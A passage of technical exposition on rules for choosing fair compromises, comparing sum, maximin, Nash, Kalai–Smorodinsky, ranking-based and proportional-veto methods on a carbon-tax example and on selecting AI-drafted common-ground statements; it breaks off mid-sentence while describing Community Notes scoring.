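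Rachmilevitch's compromise is to require that each party get at least the smaller of what the two rules would give it. The paper also describes a family of formulas, due to Joel Sobel, that take different kinds of average of the two parties' shares. The family runs from the ordinary average through the Nash product to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The same averages can be taken for three parties, and in the carbon-tax example they all agree. Sorted from smallest to largest, the shares are:

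| Proposal | Smallest share | Middle share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

B's figure in every column is at least as high as its rivals', so any formula that treats the parties' shares alike and rewards increases will rank B first. This is a much better argument for B than winning under one rule, but it still depends on accepting shares of the best attainable gain as the right basis for comparison.

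### Distance from an ideal, and targets

Compromise programming, which Po-Lung Yu and Milan Zeleny developed in 1973, starts from an ideal point where every party gets its best attainable gain. No proposal reaches that point, so the method selects the nearest one. For a chosen exponent $s \ge 1$, it minimises

$$\left( \sum_i \bigl(g_i^* - g_i(p)\bigr)^s \right)^{1/s} .$$

With $s = 1$ this is the total shortfall, which ranks proposals as the sum rule does. Raising $s$ gives more weight to the largest shortfall, and in the limit only that shortfall counts, as in the Chebyshev method for finding efficient proposals.

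The choice of $s$, which gets a lot of attention, does not affect which proposal is nearest the ideal here. A falls short of the ideal by 0, 12 and 13 points and B by 25, 0 and 6, so A is nearest for every $s$. The result depends on whether the evaluator first divides each party's shortfall by its best attainable gain. If so, B is nearest for every $s$, and the limiting case is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

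Goal programming replaces the ideal with targets and minimises the weighted total of a proposal's shortfalls from them. Another version ranks the targets and meets the most important first. The method suits parties that have published specific commitments, but it can select a dominated proposal. If the targets are ratings of 60 for X, 55 for Y and 40 for Z, D meets them exactly and B exceeds all three, yet the method scores them equally. If it also penalises overshooting, D scores better. The evaluator should therefore run the dominance test on whichever proposal the method selects.

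### What the ratings have to mean

Suppose Z reports its ratings on a scale from 0 to 200 instead of 0 to 100. Its gains double, to 10 for A, 24 for B and 36 for C. The sums become 88, 89 and 76, so the sum rule switches from A to B. The smallest gains become 10, 24 and 20, so maximin switches from C to B. Every product doubles and every share stays the same, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky choices don't change.

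The two switches affect Z in opposite ways. Under the sum, larger numbers give Z more influence, and the choice moves from Z's least favourite of the three proposals to its second favourite. Under maximin, larger numbers make Z look less in need of protection, and the choice moves away from Z's favourite.

Each rule therefore needs a different kind of information:

- The sum rule needs one point of gain to mean the same for every party. It doesn't matter whether a rating of 50 does.
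- Maximin on ratings needs a rating of 50 to mean the same for everyone. It survives any change to the scale that keeps the order of the ratings and applies to all parties alike.
- Maximin on gains needs a gain of a given size to mean the same for every party.
- The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules need no comparison between parties, but differences within each party's ratings have to be meaningful.

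Nash used utilities that measure how people choose between gambles. On such a scale, Z's gains of 12 from B and 18 from C mean that Z would be indifferent between B for certain and a two-thirds chance of C with a one-third chance of no deal. Survey ratings may not work this way. Suppose Z's choices between gambles imply ratings of 33 for A, 35 for D, 36 for B and 48 for C. Z still ranks the proposals in the same order, but B's product falls to 6,300 and C wins with 7,200.

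When parties' scales aren't comparable, evaluators often rescale them so that everyone's best outcome scores the same. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) explains that this is legitimate when ratings only represent preferences, since rescaling them changes nothing of substance. But rescaling loses information when the ratings measure a quantity that is meaningful in itself, such as years of life gained from a kidney transplant or minutes of delay to an airline's flights. For example, a patient who would gain ten years from a transplant would count the same as one who would gain one year.

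For political packages, the evaluator can ask everyone the same question and attach the same descriptions to the numbers, for example 50 for "I could live with this". This makes the scores easier to compare, but two people who say 50 may still not feel equally strongly. It therefore makes sense to run the sum and maximin rules on several plausible scales and report whether the winner changes.

### Harsanyi, Arrow and the case for adding up

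The best-known argument for the sum rule is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each party's preferences between gambles follow expected utility, meaning that the party rates a gamble by averaging its ratings of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. He assumed the same of the evaluator, and also that the evaluator is indifferent between two options whenever every party is. From these assumptions he proved that the evaluator must rank options by a weighted sum of the parties' ratings.

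A coin toss between two proposals illustrates the reasoning. Each party rates the toss at the average of its ratings of the two proposals, and the evaluator scores it at the average of their two scores. By the third assumption, the evaluator's score depends only on the parties' ratings. Since averaging the ratings always averages the score, the score must be a weighted sum of the ratings plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

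The Nash product violates the second assumption. A fair coin toss between gains of (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each party an expected gain of 5, so the toss has a product of 25, even though each outcome has a product of zero. An evaluator who follows expected utility can never rate a gamble above its best possible outcome.

Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that this counts against the assumption. If two equally needy towns want the only available bus service, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them, but a weighted sum with equal weights scores both options the same. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the ratings in the theorem describe choices between gambles, so someone who thinks well-being is a different quantity can accept all three assumptions without adding up well-being. The theorem also requires everyone to agree about the probabilities. When X thinks a vote on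 E would probably succeed and Z doesn't, the assumptions generally conflict.

Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't supply the weights, which limits its practical use. Different positive weights select A, B, C or E, as the weighted-sum search showed, so the theorem doesn't exclude any of the four efficient proposals. Anyone who cites it to support an unweighted sum still has to argue that one point on X's scale should count the same as one point on Z's.

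People sometimes cite Arrow's theorem of 1951 as proof that every such rule is doomed. It applies to rules that use only each person's ranking of the options. With three or more options, no such rule can do all of the following:

- produce a consistent overall ranking from any set of individual rankings
- put one option above another when everyone does
- rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two
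- avoid making one person a dictator.

Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when ratings express how strongly each person feels, as long as the ratings can't be compared between people. The sum and maximin rules avoid the result by comparing ratings between people. The Nash product avoids it by making the ranking of two proposals depend partly on a third option, the fallback. When Z's fallback is 30, C has a higher product than A, 7,200 against 5,400. If Z's fallback drops to 15, A has the higher product, 21,600 against 13,200, although nobody has changed their rating of A or C.

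Arrow called his third condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is also the usual name for Nash's condition. Nash's condition, which his rule satisfies, covers cases where options are removed and the fallback stays the same. Arrow's forbids anything outside the pair being compared, including the fallback, from influencing the result. Methods that use only rankings, including most voting rules, must violate at least one of Arrow's conditions.

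### How much total welfare fair rules can cost

Choosing B or C over A means accepting a smaller total. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis named this loss the *price of fairness* in 2011. If $S$ is the highest possible total and $F$ is the total under the fair rule, the price is

$$\frac{S - F}{S} .$$

In the carbon-tax example it is 7% for the Nash choice and 30% for maximin, counting only proposals that no party would refuse.

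Bertsimas and colleagues proved limits on how far the product and maximin rules can reduce the parties' total gain below its maximum when every party's best attainable gain is the same and the parties can mix agreements. With $n$ parties, the loss as a fraction of that maximum is at most $1 - (2\sqrt{n} - 1)/n$ under the product rule and at most $1 - 4n/(n+1)^2$ under maximin.

| Parties | Most the product rule can cost | Most maximin can cost |
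|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11% |
| 3 | 18% | 25% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* lowers the figure for two parties under the product rule to 6.7%, and shows that some set of possible agreements reaches it. When the parties' best attainable gains differ, the loss can be much larger. It is worst when one party could gain a great deal and many others could gain very little, and with enough parties nearly the whole total can be lost. The carbon-tax gains are unequal in this way, so the loss from choosing C can exceed the 25% in the table.

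Typical losses may be far smaller than the worst case. Glazner and Leshem studied how to divide many goods among many people when each person's value for each good is drawn independently from the same distribution. If extremely high values are rare enough, the share of total value lost under maximin shrinks towards zero as the numbers of people and goods grow, because almost everyone can get something they value highly.

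The convergence is slow, however. If there are as many goods as people and values follow an exponential distribution, Glazner and Leshem's formula gives the worst-off of 1,000 people about two thirds of the average in the allocation with the highest total value. With a million people, the share rises to 78%. The true loss is smaller than these figures imply, since everyone else gets more than the worst-off person. The assumptions also fit political negotiations poorly, because those involve a few parties, a few packages and interests that conflict systematically.

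The cost can run in the other direction too. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare*, measured how badly each rule can treat the worst-off person. People approve or disapprove of projects, and each person's rating is the fraction of the budget that goes to projects they approve of. Suppose nine residents want a bus line and one wants a cycle path:

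| Rule | Bus line | Cycle path |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | 0% |
| Nash product | 90% | 10% |
| Maximin | 50% | 50% |

The cyclist gets nothing under the sum rule. Tang and colleagues prove that the product rule always gives the worst-off of $n$ people at least about $2/n$ of what they would get under maximin. The example here is at that minimum, with 10% under the product rule and 50% under maximin.

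They also compared seven rules on six fairness conditions. One condition requires that a group of people who want the same things control a share of the budget in proportion to its size. Another requires that no group could make all its members better off by taking its proportional share and spending it alone. Only the product rule satisfied all six. Maximin satisfied only the condition that each person gets at least $1/n$, because it gives nine people with identical wishes no more weight than one person. This is a strong argument for using the product rule to divide a budget among groups of different sizes, but a weaker one when the parties must adopt a single text as a whole.

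### Picking a point from a computed frontier

Engineers who have computed a frontier of several hundred designs also have to choose one, usually with a single decision-maker. *Analyzing bi-objective optimization Pareto fronts using square shape slope index and NSGA-II* (Al-Majali and Zobaa, 2025) groups the methods for choosing by whether the decision-maker states preferences before, during or after the search. Waiting until afterwards lets people see the real trade-offs before they commit to weights.

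Most of these methods use two reference points, the ideal point and its opposite, the *nadir*, which combines the worst value of each objective on the frontier. The evaluator then rescales each objective from 0 at the nadir to 1 at the ideal. Three common methods use the rescaled numbers as follows:

- *Minimum Manhattan distance* selects the option with the smallest total shortfall from the ideal.
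- *TOPSIS* looks for an option that is close to the ideal and far from the nadir. It divides the distance from the nadir by the sum of the two distances.
- *VIKOR* scores options on a mixture of their total shortfall and their largest single shortfall.

On the full carbon-tax frontier of A, B, C and E, the first two methods pick E, with a TOPSIS score of 0.59 against 0.50 for B. VIKOR picks B if both kinds of shortfall count equally. When the evaluator removes E first, the ideal and the nadir both move, and all three methods pick B. Because the ideal and the nadir depend on which proposals are on the frontier, a proposal that Z would never sign can still affect the ranking of proposals Z might sign. A negotiator can avoid this by applying the fallback test before computing the ideal and the nadir.

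Al-Majali and Zobaa propose a new index for two objectives that looks for the most balanced option. If $a$ and $b$ are an option's two costs, rescaled from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst, the index is

$$\left| \frac{1}{2}\left( \frac{a}{b} + \frac{1-a}{1-b} \right) - 1 \right| ,$$

and lower is better. It is zero when the costs are equal, as intended. But it is also zero whenever $b$ is 0.5, whatever $a$ is, so an option with costs of 0.1 and 0.5 counts as perfectly balanced. Simple formulas like the smallest share are easier to check and to explain to the party that loses.

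### Which rule to use

The right rule depends on what the parties are deciding and what their ratings can support. The evaluator applies the rules in the table only after running the dominance test and, for agreements between parties, the fallback test.

| Rule | Where it suits | What the ratings must support | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains | A long series of decisions whose gains and losses even out, or a deal with compensation | Comparing the size of gains between parties | A |
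| Maximin or leximin | Decisions where a poor result for the weakest party would be serious | Comparing gains, or levels of well-being, between parties | C |
| Nash product | Negotiations where any party can walk away and the scales aren't comparable | A reliable fallback and meaningful differences within each party's ratings | B |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Negotiations over a fixed set of options, where the parties accept that higher prospects justify a higher gain | The same as for the Nash product, plus each party's best attainable gain | B |
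| Compromise programming | One decision-maker with several aims and no firm targets | A defensible way to put the objectives on a common scale | A on raw points, B on shares |
| Goal programming | Parties or ministers with published targets | Targets, and weights for missing them | Depends on the targets |

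## Judging a compromise from rankings alone

The rules that add, multiply or compare gains need ratings whose sizes mean something. An evaluator who can't get such ratings, or doesn't trust them, may still be able to find out which proposals each party prefers to which. The carbon-tax ratings give these rankings:

| Rank | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | E | C |
| 2 | A | B | B |
| 3 | B | D | D |
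| 4 | D | C | A |
| 5 | C | A | E |

Rankings depend less than ratings on how preferences are measured. When Z's ratings came from choices between gambles, the product rule switched from B to C, although Z's order of preference was the same. A rule that uses only the order gives the same answer in both cases. But every step in a ranking counts the same, even though Y's rating falls by 20 points from E to B and by only 2 from C to A. Rankings of the five proposals also leave out the fallback, which Z would put between A and E.

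### What a majority chooses

X and Y both rank E first, so E beats each of the other four proposals by two votes to one. An option that wins every such comparison is called a *Condorcet winner*, and many voting rules always select it when there is one. But Z ranks E last and would prefer no deal to E. The vote would be the same even if E ruined Z, because a majority comparison only counts how many people are on each side.

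Majority voting does better after the evaluator removes the proposals that some party would refuse. Without E, B wins every comparison because Y and Z prefer it to A, X and Y prefer it to C, and all three prefer it to D.

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, measured the harm that majority voting can do and the agreements lost by preventing it. Language models represented three groups, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. One of them made a final offer, and if the vote failed, every group received a known fallback payoff. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which only one available plan helped every group. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 final offers passed, and each left one group below its fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both helped all three groups.

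The veto prevented the harm mostly by preventing agreement. Another 60 games under unanimity, played by the open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B, show why. In all 60, the party at risk of a loss asked for a plan that would have helped everyone, but the proposer put such a plan to the vote in only six. For example, in one game with fallback payoffs of 41, 42 and 42, the second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, which the second voted down.

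When the proposer could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Picking plans at random would do about as well, since two of the four plans helped everyone. The voters approved every offer that was good for all three groups, so the failures came from the proposer's choice of plan. The proposer and voters were models with complete information about the payoffs, and human negotiators may behave differently. Still, a mediator can easily copy the most useful part of the experiment by counting the groups that would gain under each draft before choosing one to put to a vote.

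### Going down the rankings until enough parties agree

The economist Murat Sertel proposed the *majoritarian compromise* in 1986. *Social acceptability and the majoritarian compromise rule* (Diss, Gassi and Moyouwou, 2022) defines it in terms of the satisfaction that a majority can share. This amounts to going down every voter's ranking one place at a time until at least half the voters rank the same option at that place or higher. If several options qualify, the one that the most voters rank that high wins. On the carbon-tax list, the procedure stops at first place, and E wins.

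Diss and colleagues ask whether the winner is always *socially acceptable*, meaning that at least as many voters put it in the top half of their ranking as in the bottom half. It always is when the number of options is even. When the number of options $m$ is odd, this is guaranteed only for up to $2m+2$ voters if the number of voters is even, and up to $m+2$ if it is odd. Three parties and five proposals are within the limit, and E is socially acceptable, as is B. The standard doesn't help Z, because it also depends on how many voters are on each side.

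Brams and Kilgour (1998), in *Fallback Bargaining*, use the same procedure but continue until every party agrees. (The "fallback" in the name refers to falling back to less preferred options. It has nothing to do with what happens if talks fail.) In the example:

1. First choices give E two supporters and C one.
2. Adding second choices gives B and E two supporters each, and A and C one each.
3. Adding third choices gives B all three, so B wins.

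The winner is always the proposal whose worst rank is best. B's worst rank is third, D's is fourth, and the other three each come last for somebody. Fallback bargaining is therefore the maximin rule applied to ranks instead of points. De Clippel and Eliaz note that the two-party version is also called "unanimity compromise" and "Rawlsian arbitration rule". The same rule can describe how one person, such as someone looking for an apartment, chooses between options on conflicting criteria.

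Both rules belong to a family in which the evaluator chooses $q$, the number of voters who have to agree. Here $q=2$ gives E and $q=3$ gives B. A higher threshold protects more people, but it isn't better for every purpose. *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (2026) proves that in the spatial model, with a threshold of half the voters, the total distance from the voters' ideal points to the winner is at most five times the smallest possible. Lowering the threshold to about 38% improves that bound to about 4.2. Total distance is a utilitarian measure, so it gives no extra weight to the voter who is furthest away.

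A draft's place in a ranking also depends on which other drafts are on the list. Suppose someone adds three near-copies of A, each slightly worse than A for everyone. X ranks all three above B, so B drops from third to sixth in X's ranking. A's worst place is still fifth, in Y's ranking, so A now wins. Removing dominated drafts before ranking the rest prevents this particular trick.

Under these rules the parties have to be willing to concede, but some may concede much more than others. Another approach defines a compromise by its outcome, as the proposal under which every party gives up about the same amount. The table shows how many places each proposal ranks below each party's favourite.

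| Proposal | X's loss | Y's loss | Z's loss | Largest minus smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

B and D tie on equal loss because every party ranks D exactly one place below B. Equal loss can therefore favour a dominated proposal, so its supporters consider only efficient ones, which leaves B. Even among efficient proposals, the result can look odd. Suppose one option gives three parties outcomes 0, 3 and 3 places below their favourites, and another gives them outcomes 4, 2 and 4 places below. The second spreads the losses more evenly, with a gap of 2 instead of 3. But it moves the first party from its favourite to its fifth choice and makes the third party worse off too, while the second party gains only one place. Fallback bargaining would pick the first option, which seems right.

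### Two parties and a continuous range of policies

Counting places works for a list of drafts, but not for a tax rate, which can take any value in a range. Echenique and Núñez (2026) extend the idea to such cases when there are two parties, in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*.

Let a policy be a number $x$ between 0 and 1. Caesar wants it low and has utility $1-x$, while Bibulus wants it high and has utility $\sqrt{x}$. Maximin sets $1-x=\sqrt{x}$, which gives $x \approx 0.38$. But Bibulus's preferences would be the same if we wrote his utility as $x$, and maximin would then give 0.5. If we know only how each man ranks the policies, we have no reason to choose one formula over the other.

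Echenique and Núñez replace both utilities with a share. A party's satisfaction with $x$ is the fraction of all policies that it finds no better than $x$:

$$s_i(x) = \nu\bigl(\{\,y : \text{party } i \text{ finds } y \text{ no better than } x\,\}\bigr) ,$$

where $\nu$ measures the size of a set of policies, with the whole range having size 1. The compromise is the policy that maximises the smaller of $s_1(x)$ and $s_2(x)$. If size means length, Caesar's share is $1-x$ and Bibulus's is $x$, so the compromise is 0.5 whichever formulas we started from.

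On a finite list with equal weights, this is the same as fallback bargaining. If only X and Z were negotiating over the carbon tax, X would find three of the five proposals no better than B (counting B itself), and Z would find four no better. B's smaller share is therefore 60%, and the smaller share for every other proposal is at most 40%.

Except when a party's satisfaction has a local peak at the compromise, both parties get the same share, and it is at least one half. If both shares were below one half, the policies that Caesar finds no better and those that Bibulus finds no better could not cover the whole range. Both men would then prefer some other policy, so the original would not have been the best compromise.

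Echenique and Núñez also design a negotiation that reaches this result without an arbitrator who knows what the parties want:

1. Caesar offers a set of policies.
2. Bibulus either picks a policy from that set, which ends the negotiation, or rejects it and offers a set of his own. His set must be at least as large as Caesar's.
3. If Bibulus made a counteroffer, Caesar must pick a policy from it.

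Suppose Caesar offers everything from 0 to 0.4. Bibulus can get at most 0.4 by accepting, but he can instead reject the offer and propose everything from 0.6 to 1, which is just as large. Caesar then has to settle for 0.6. If Caesar instead offers everything from 0 to 0.6, Bibulus accepts and picks 0.6. Caesar does best by offering everything from 0 to 0.5. Bibulus can then take 0.5, or counter with everything from 0.5 to 1, from which Caesar would pick 0.5. A smaller first offer leaves Caesar worse off because the size requirement lets Bibulus reply with an equally small one.

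The same reasoning works for other preferences. Caesar offers every policy that Bibulus finds no better than the compromise. Any counteroffer must be at least as large, so Caesar's favourite policy in it is at least as good for him as the compromise. Because the compromise is efficient, that policy can't be better for Bibulus than the compromise.

This negotiation also removes a reason to exaggerate. If Bibulus's favourite policy were 0.5 instead of 1, and he liked policies less the further they were from it, the compromise would move to one third. If an arbitrator asked him for his favourite, he would have a reason to answer 1, since that would get him 0.5. In the negotiation, nobody asks him for his favourite. However, the proof assumes that each man can predict what the other will choose, and Echenique and Núñez have not yet tested the procedure with people.

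The procedure works only for two parties, and Echenique and Núñez expect it to be hard to extend to more. It also doesn't let either party walk away. If Caesar's fallback is as good for him as $x=0.3$, the procedure still leaves him with $x=0.5$. Echenique and Núñez suggest adding an outside option as one possible extension.

The last limit is that the compromise depends on $\nu$, the measure of size. In the example, the compromise is the policy with half of the total size on either side. If the parties agree that policies below 0.2 make up half of what is worth considering, the compromise moves to 0.2. Echenique and Núñez prove that any efficient policy except the parties' favourites can be the compromise under some measure of size. Length is a natural measure for a tax rate, but written proposals have no obvious equivalent.

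### A veto in proportion to size

The economist Hervé Moulin developed an approach in 1981 that works for any number of parties. Every group of voters can veto a share of the alternatives roughly in proportion to its size. With $n$ voters and $m$ alternatives, a group $T$ *blocks* proposal $p$ if there is a set $S$ of alternatives that every member of $T$ prefers to $p$, and

$$\frac{|S|}{m} > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} .$$

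The *proportional veto core* is the set of proposals that no group can block. To block a proposal, a group's members must agree that enough of the alternatives are better, from nearly all of them for a small group to only a few for a large one.

When X, Y and Z are equal in size, a single party can block a proposal if it prefers four others, two parties can if they both prefer the same two others, and all three can if they all prefer the same one. Each party can therefore block its last choice, which eliminates C, A and E. All three together can block D because they all prefer B. B is the only proposal in the core because no party or group can block it. X and Y both prefer E to B, but a pair needs two such proposals, and neither of the other pairs has even one.

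This protection depends on Z's share of the voters. If Z had a fifth or less, it could no longer block E. If it had less than a fifth, and X and Y were equal in size, X and Y could also block B, leaving E as the only proposal in the core. The core may be a reasonable test for a public statement on behalf of a large population, where giving every small group a full veto would leave nothing to say, but it is a poor test of an agreement that Z has to sign.

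Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, use the core to score proposals. They add a number $\epsilon$ to the right-hand side of the inequality, which makes blocking harder. A proposal's *critical epsilon* is the smallest $\epsilon \ge 0$ at which no group blocks it, so lower is better. On a finite list, it is the largest value of $|T|/n + |S|/m - 1$ across all groups, or zero if that value is negative.

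| Proposal | Strongest objection | Calculation | Critical epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | None strong enough to block | – | 0 |
| E | Z prefers the other four | 1/3 + 4/5 − 1 | 0.13 |
| D | All three prefer B | 1 + 1/5 − 1 | 0.20 |
| A | Y and Z prefer B, C and D | 2/3 + 3/5 − 1 | 0.27 |
| C | X and Y prefer B, D and E | 2/3 + 3/5 − 1 | 0.27 |

E comes second, ahead of D, even though D helps every party and E leaves Z worse off than no deal. The score doesn't account for the fallback, so Z's objection to E counts only as a last-place ranking by one party. Adding the fallback as a sixth option doesn't solve the problem, since A, C, D and E then all tie at 0.17. Removing E before calculating anything works better. B still scores zero, followed by C at 0.17, D at 0.25 and A at 0.42.

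### Finding a text in the core when the drafts never run out

A language model can write any number of drafts, so there may be no finite list of texts to count. Chooi and colleagues therefore replace the fraction $|S|/m$ with the probability that a randomly generated text belongs to $S$. With infinitely many texts, the core can be empty when $\epsilon$ is zero. For example, if everyone prefers higher-numbered texts and there is no highest number, the whole population can block every text in favour of the next one. For any $\epsilon$ above zero, the core is not empty, and a random draft is in it with probability at least $\epsilon$.

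Their method for finding such a text is short:

1. Generate a large number of texts.
2. Pick a voter at random, ask which of the remaining texts they like least, and remove it.
3. Repeat the second step until one text is left.

To see why this works, suppose a group of the selected voters wants to block the survivor. The survivor was still available whenever a member of the group removed a text, so that member preferred the survivor to the removed text. None of the removed texts can therefore be among the alternatives that the whole group prefers to the survivor. Since the group removed a share of the texts proportional to its size, too few are left for it to block the survivor.

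Selecting voters at random is risky with only three parties and five proposals, because one party may get several turns. If each party removes one proposal in turn, X removes C, Y removes A, Z removes E, and whoever goes next removes D, so B wins. If a lottery decides who goes each time, B wins only 72% of the time and E wins 20%. It is therefore better to take turns when there are few parties.

Larger samples reduce the effect of luck, and Chooi and colleagues prove how large they have to be. A sample of 30 texts has a 95% chance of containing one with a critical epsilon of at most 0.1, and the number needed grows with $1/\epsilon$. To identify such a text with the same probability, their formula requires about 10,800 texts and 10,800 questions to voters, and both numbers grow with roughly $1/\epsilon^2$. No method can do much better in the worst case, which is like working out which side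 a slightly biased coin favours. The required numbers don't depend on the size of the population.

No voter will pick a least favourite from 10,800 texts, but voters can compare two at a time. Finding the worst of $k$ texts takes $k-1$ comparisons, so a run that starts with 20 texts and removes one each turn takes 190 comparisons over 19 turns. The theory doesn't guarantee a good result from 20 texts, so experiments are needed to test whether 20 is enough.

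### Majority rules and the veto core in experiments

Chooi and colleagues developed their method partly as a criticism of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts group statements and selects among them with the *Schulze rule*. The rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, so it would pick E. It is also *clone-proof*, so adding exact copies of an option doesn't change which kind of option wins.

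Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements that voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule selects it, because the 99 neutral statements count no more than one would. Under the proportional veto, any group with more than 1% of the voters can block the insult if its members prefer the neutral statements. A 51% majority that prefers the insult can't block the neutral statements, because there is only one statement it likes better.

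To test how much this matters for ordinary statements, Chooi and colleagues used OpenAI's model GPT-5 mini to play 100 synthetic Americans, with personas that varied in age, job, religion and politics. For each of six political topics, the model wrote one statement from each persona's point of view and then ranked all 100 statements as each persona would. The selection rules used only 20 random voters and 20 random statements, but the scores use all 100 of each. Other methods used a GPT model to write a new statement. The table gives the average critical epsilon on two of the topics and, where Chooi and colleagues report it, for a population of only conservatives.

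| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Abortion, conservatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto-based rule | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0013 |
| Borda count (points for each place) | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | – |
| Schulze rule | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | – |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | – |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | – |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.1751 |
| Model knows only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0093 | 0.2775 |
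| Model sees the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0108 | 0.2313 |
| Model also sees the rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0053 | 0.1980 |
| Model sees statements and personas | 0.0030 | 0.0060 | 0.1065 |

The veto-based rule, which always picks from the core of the sample, had the lowest average on all six topics. Samples of 20 were therefore enough in practice. Plurality, which counts first choices, did worse than a random choice on every topic. This is a strong reason not to use it to select a common-ground statement.

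The case against the Schulze rule is weaker. Its average score on abortion was more than ten times that of the veto-based rule but still only about 0.01, and three quarters of its selections scored below that. The difference is clearer in the rare bad cases, where the 99th percentile on abortion was 0.14 for the Schulze rule and 0.02 for the veto-based rule. The Borda count, which is easy to explain, came second among the five voting rules in the table on every topic.

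Majority rules may also be more dangerous than the experiment suggests, because the model was instructed to write "bridging" statements that aim for common ground, so the pool contained few texts like the insult or proposal E. The experiment also used simulated voters, but Chooi and colleagues found that the rules came in the same order when applied to real rankings, including those from Polish local elections, Eurovision and the Habermas Machine study.

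A model asked to write a compromise directly can miss the middle of the group it is writing for, as the results for conservatives show. With a mixed population, the model's statements scored about as well as the better voting rules. With only conservatives, its statement on abortion was worse than a random one unless it had seen the voters' personas, and even then its score was about 80 times that of the veto-based rule's choice (lower scores are better). The model that knew just the topic averaged 0.2775 on abortion with only conservatives, compared with 0.0185 with only progressives.

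### Who decides which drafts are likely

In the example of the insult, the veto works because few of the drafts contain insults. But a minority can lose its veto if someone adds near-copies of a proposal. Suppose the drafter of the carbon-tax package adds one near-copy of E, which every party ranks next to the original. Z now prefers only four of the six proposals to the better version of E. That is exactly two thirds, and a party with a third of the votes needs more than two thirds, so Z can no longer veto that version. With a second near-copy, X and Y can block B, and only versions of E are left in the core. The Schulze rule would make this tactic pointless because it resists copies, although that resistance hurt the minority in the example of the insult.

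Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the distribution of texts broadly acceptable. They suggest using a base model, which hasn't yet been trained to be an assistant, because such models seem more politically moderate. Another option, which they used in their experiments, is to pick a voter at random and have the model write from that person's point of view. Each group's views then appear among the drafts about as often as the group appears in the population.

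Spreading probability evenly over every possible text can fail badly. Suppose the possible texts form a line from 0 to 1, 99 voters like only the text at 0, and one voter likes only the text at 1. Each of these two texts has zero probability under an even spread, so the voters may end up with a text that nobody likes.

Drawing a random voter for each draft seems the most defensible choice for a public consultation, because nobody can gain influence by submitting many versions of the same text. In a negotiation between a few parties, the equivalent is for each party to get the same number of drafts, or a number proportional to its seats. If one side controls the model that writes the drafts, a low critical epsilon is only weak evidence that a text is common ground.

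## Scoring AI-drafted text with people's ratings

Chooi and colleagues used simulated voters in their main experiment. Other researchers have asked people to rate the texts, and they turn the ratings into scores in different ways. The two oldest systems, Polis and Community Notes, began by ranking text that their users wrote, but the same scoring methods work on drafts from a language model.

### Combining approval across groups

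In a Polis consultation, participants vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's short statements, and the software groups people who vote alike. Its *group-informed consensus* score estimates how likely each group is to agree with a statement and multiplies the estimates. If $v_g$ members of group $g$ voted on the statement and $a_g$ of them agreed, the score is

$$\prod_g \frac{a_g + 1}{v_g + 2} .$$

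Adding 1 to the votes in favour and 2 to the total prevents a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. Three votes in favour out of three count as 80% agreement, and 300 out of 300 count as 99.7%.

Apart from that adjustment, the score is a Nash product with every group's fallback set to zero. To see how the zero fallback affects the score, suppose the carbon-tax ratings are the percentages of each party's members who agree with each proposal.

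| Proposal | Product of approval percentages | Lowest approval | Product of gains above the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 151,200 | 35 | 5,400 |
| B | **163,800** | 42 | **12,600** |
| C | 120,000 | **48** | 7,200 |
| D | 132,000 | 40 | 7,500 |
| E | 152,000 | 20 | Fails the fallback test |

B comes first either way, but E is now second, even though the fallback test would exclude it. E would win if 22% of Z's members agreed with it instead of 20%, although 30% of them agree with having no deal. A fallback of zero is reasonable for a statement of opinion, because nobody is worse off if the statement isn't adopted. For a package that might become law, the evaluator should also ask people to rate the fallback and subtract that rating from the package's.

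The product gives every group the same weight, whatever its size. This helps small groups, but only those that the software identifies. Chooi and colleagues point out that the veto core gives guarantees to every possible group of voters. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. Agreement of 70% in every group gives 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five, so scores from consultations with different numbers of groups aren't comparable.

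Another option is to score a statement by its approval rate in the least favourable group, which applies the maximin rule to approval. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses this to measure *bridging*, or support from opposing sides, on four Polis datasets with two main groups each. Suppose 90% of one group and 50% of the other support one statement, while 65% of each support another. Multiplying the approval rates favours the first statement, by 0.45 to 0.42, while taking the minimum favours the second, by 0.65 to 0.50.

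Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, has to deal with unbalanced voting. Users write notes on misleading posts and other users rate how helpful the notes are, so one political side may supply most of the ratings. As *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, the system shows a note publicly only if it has cross-partisan support. It predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ with a statistical model:

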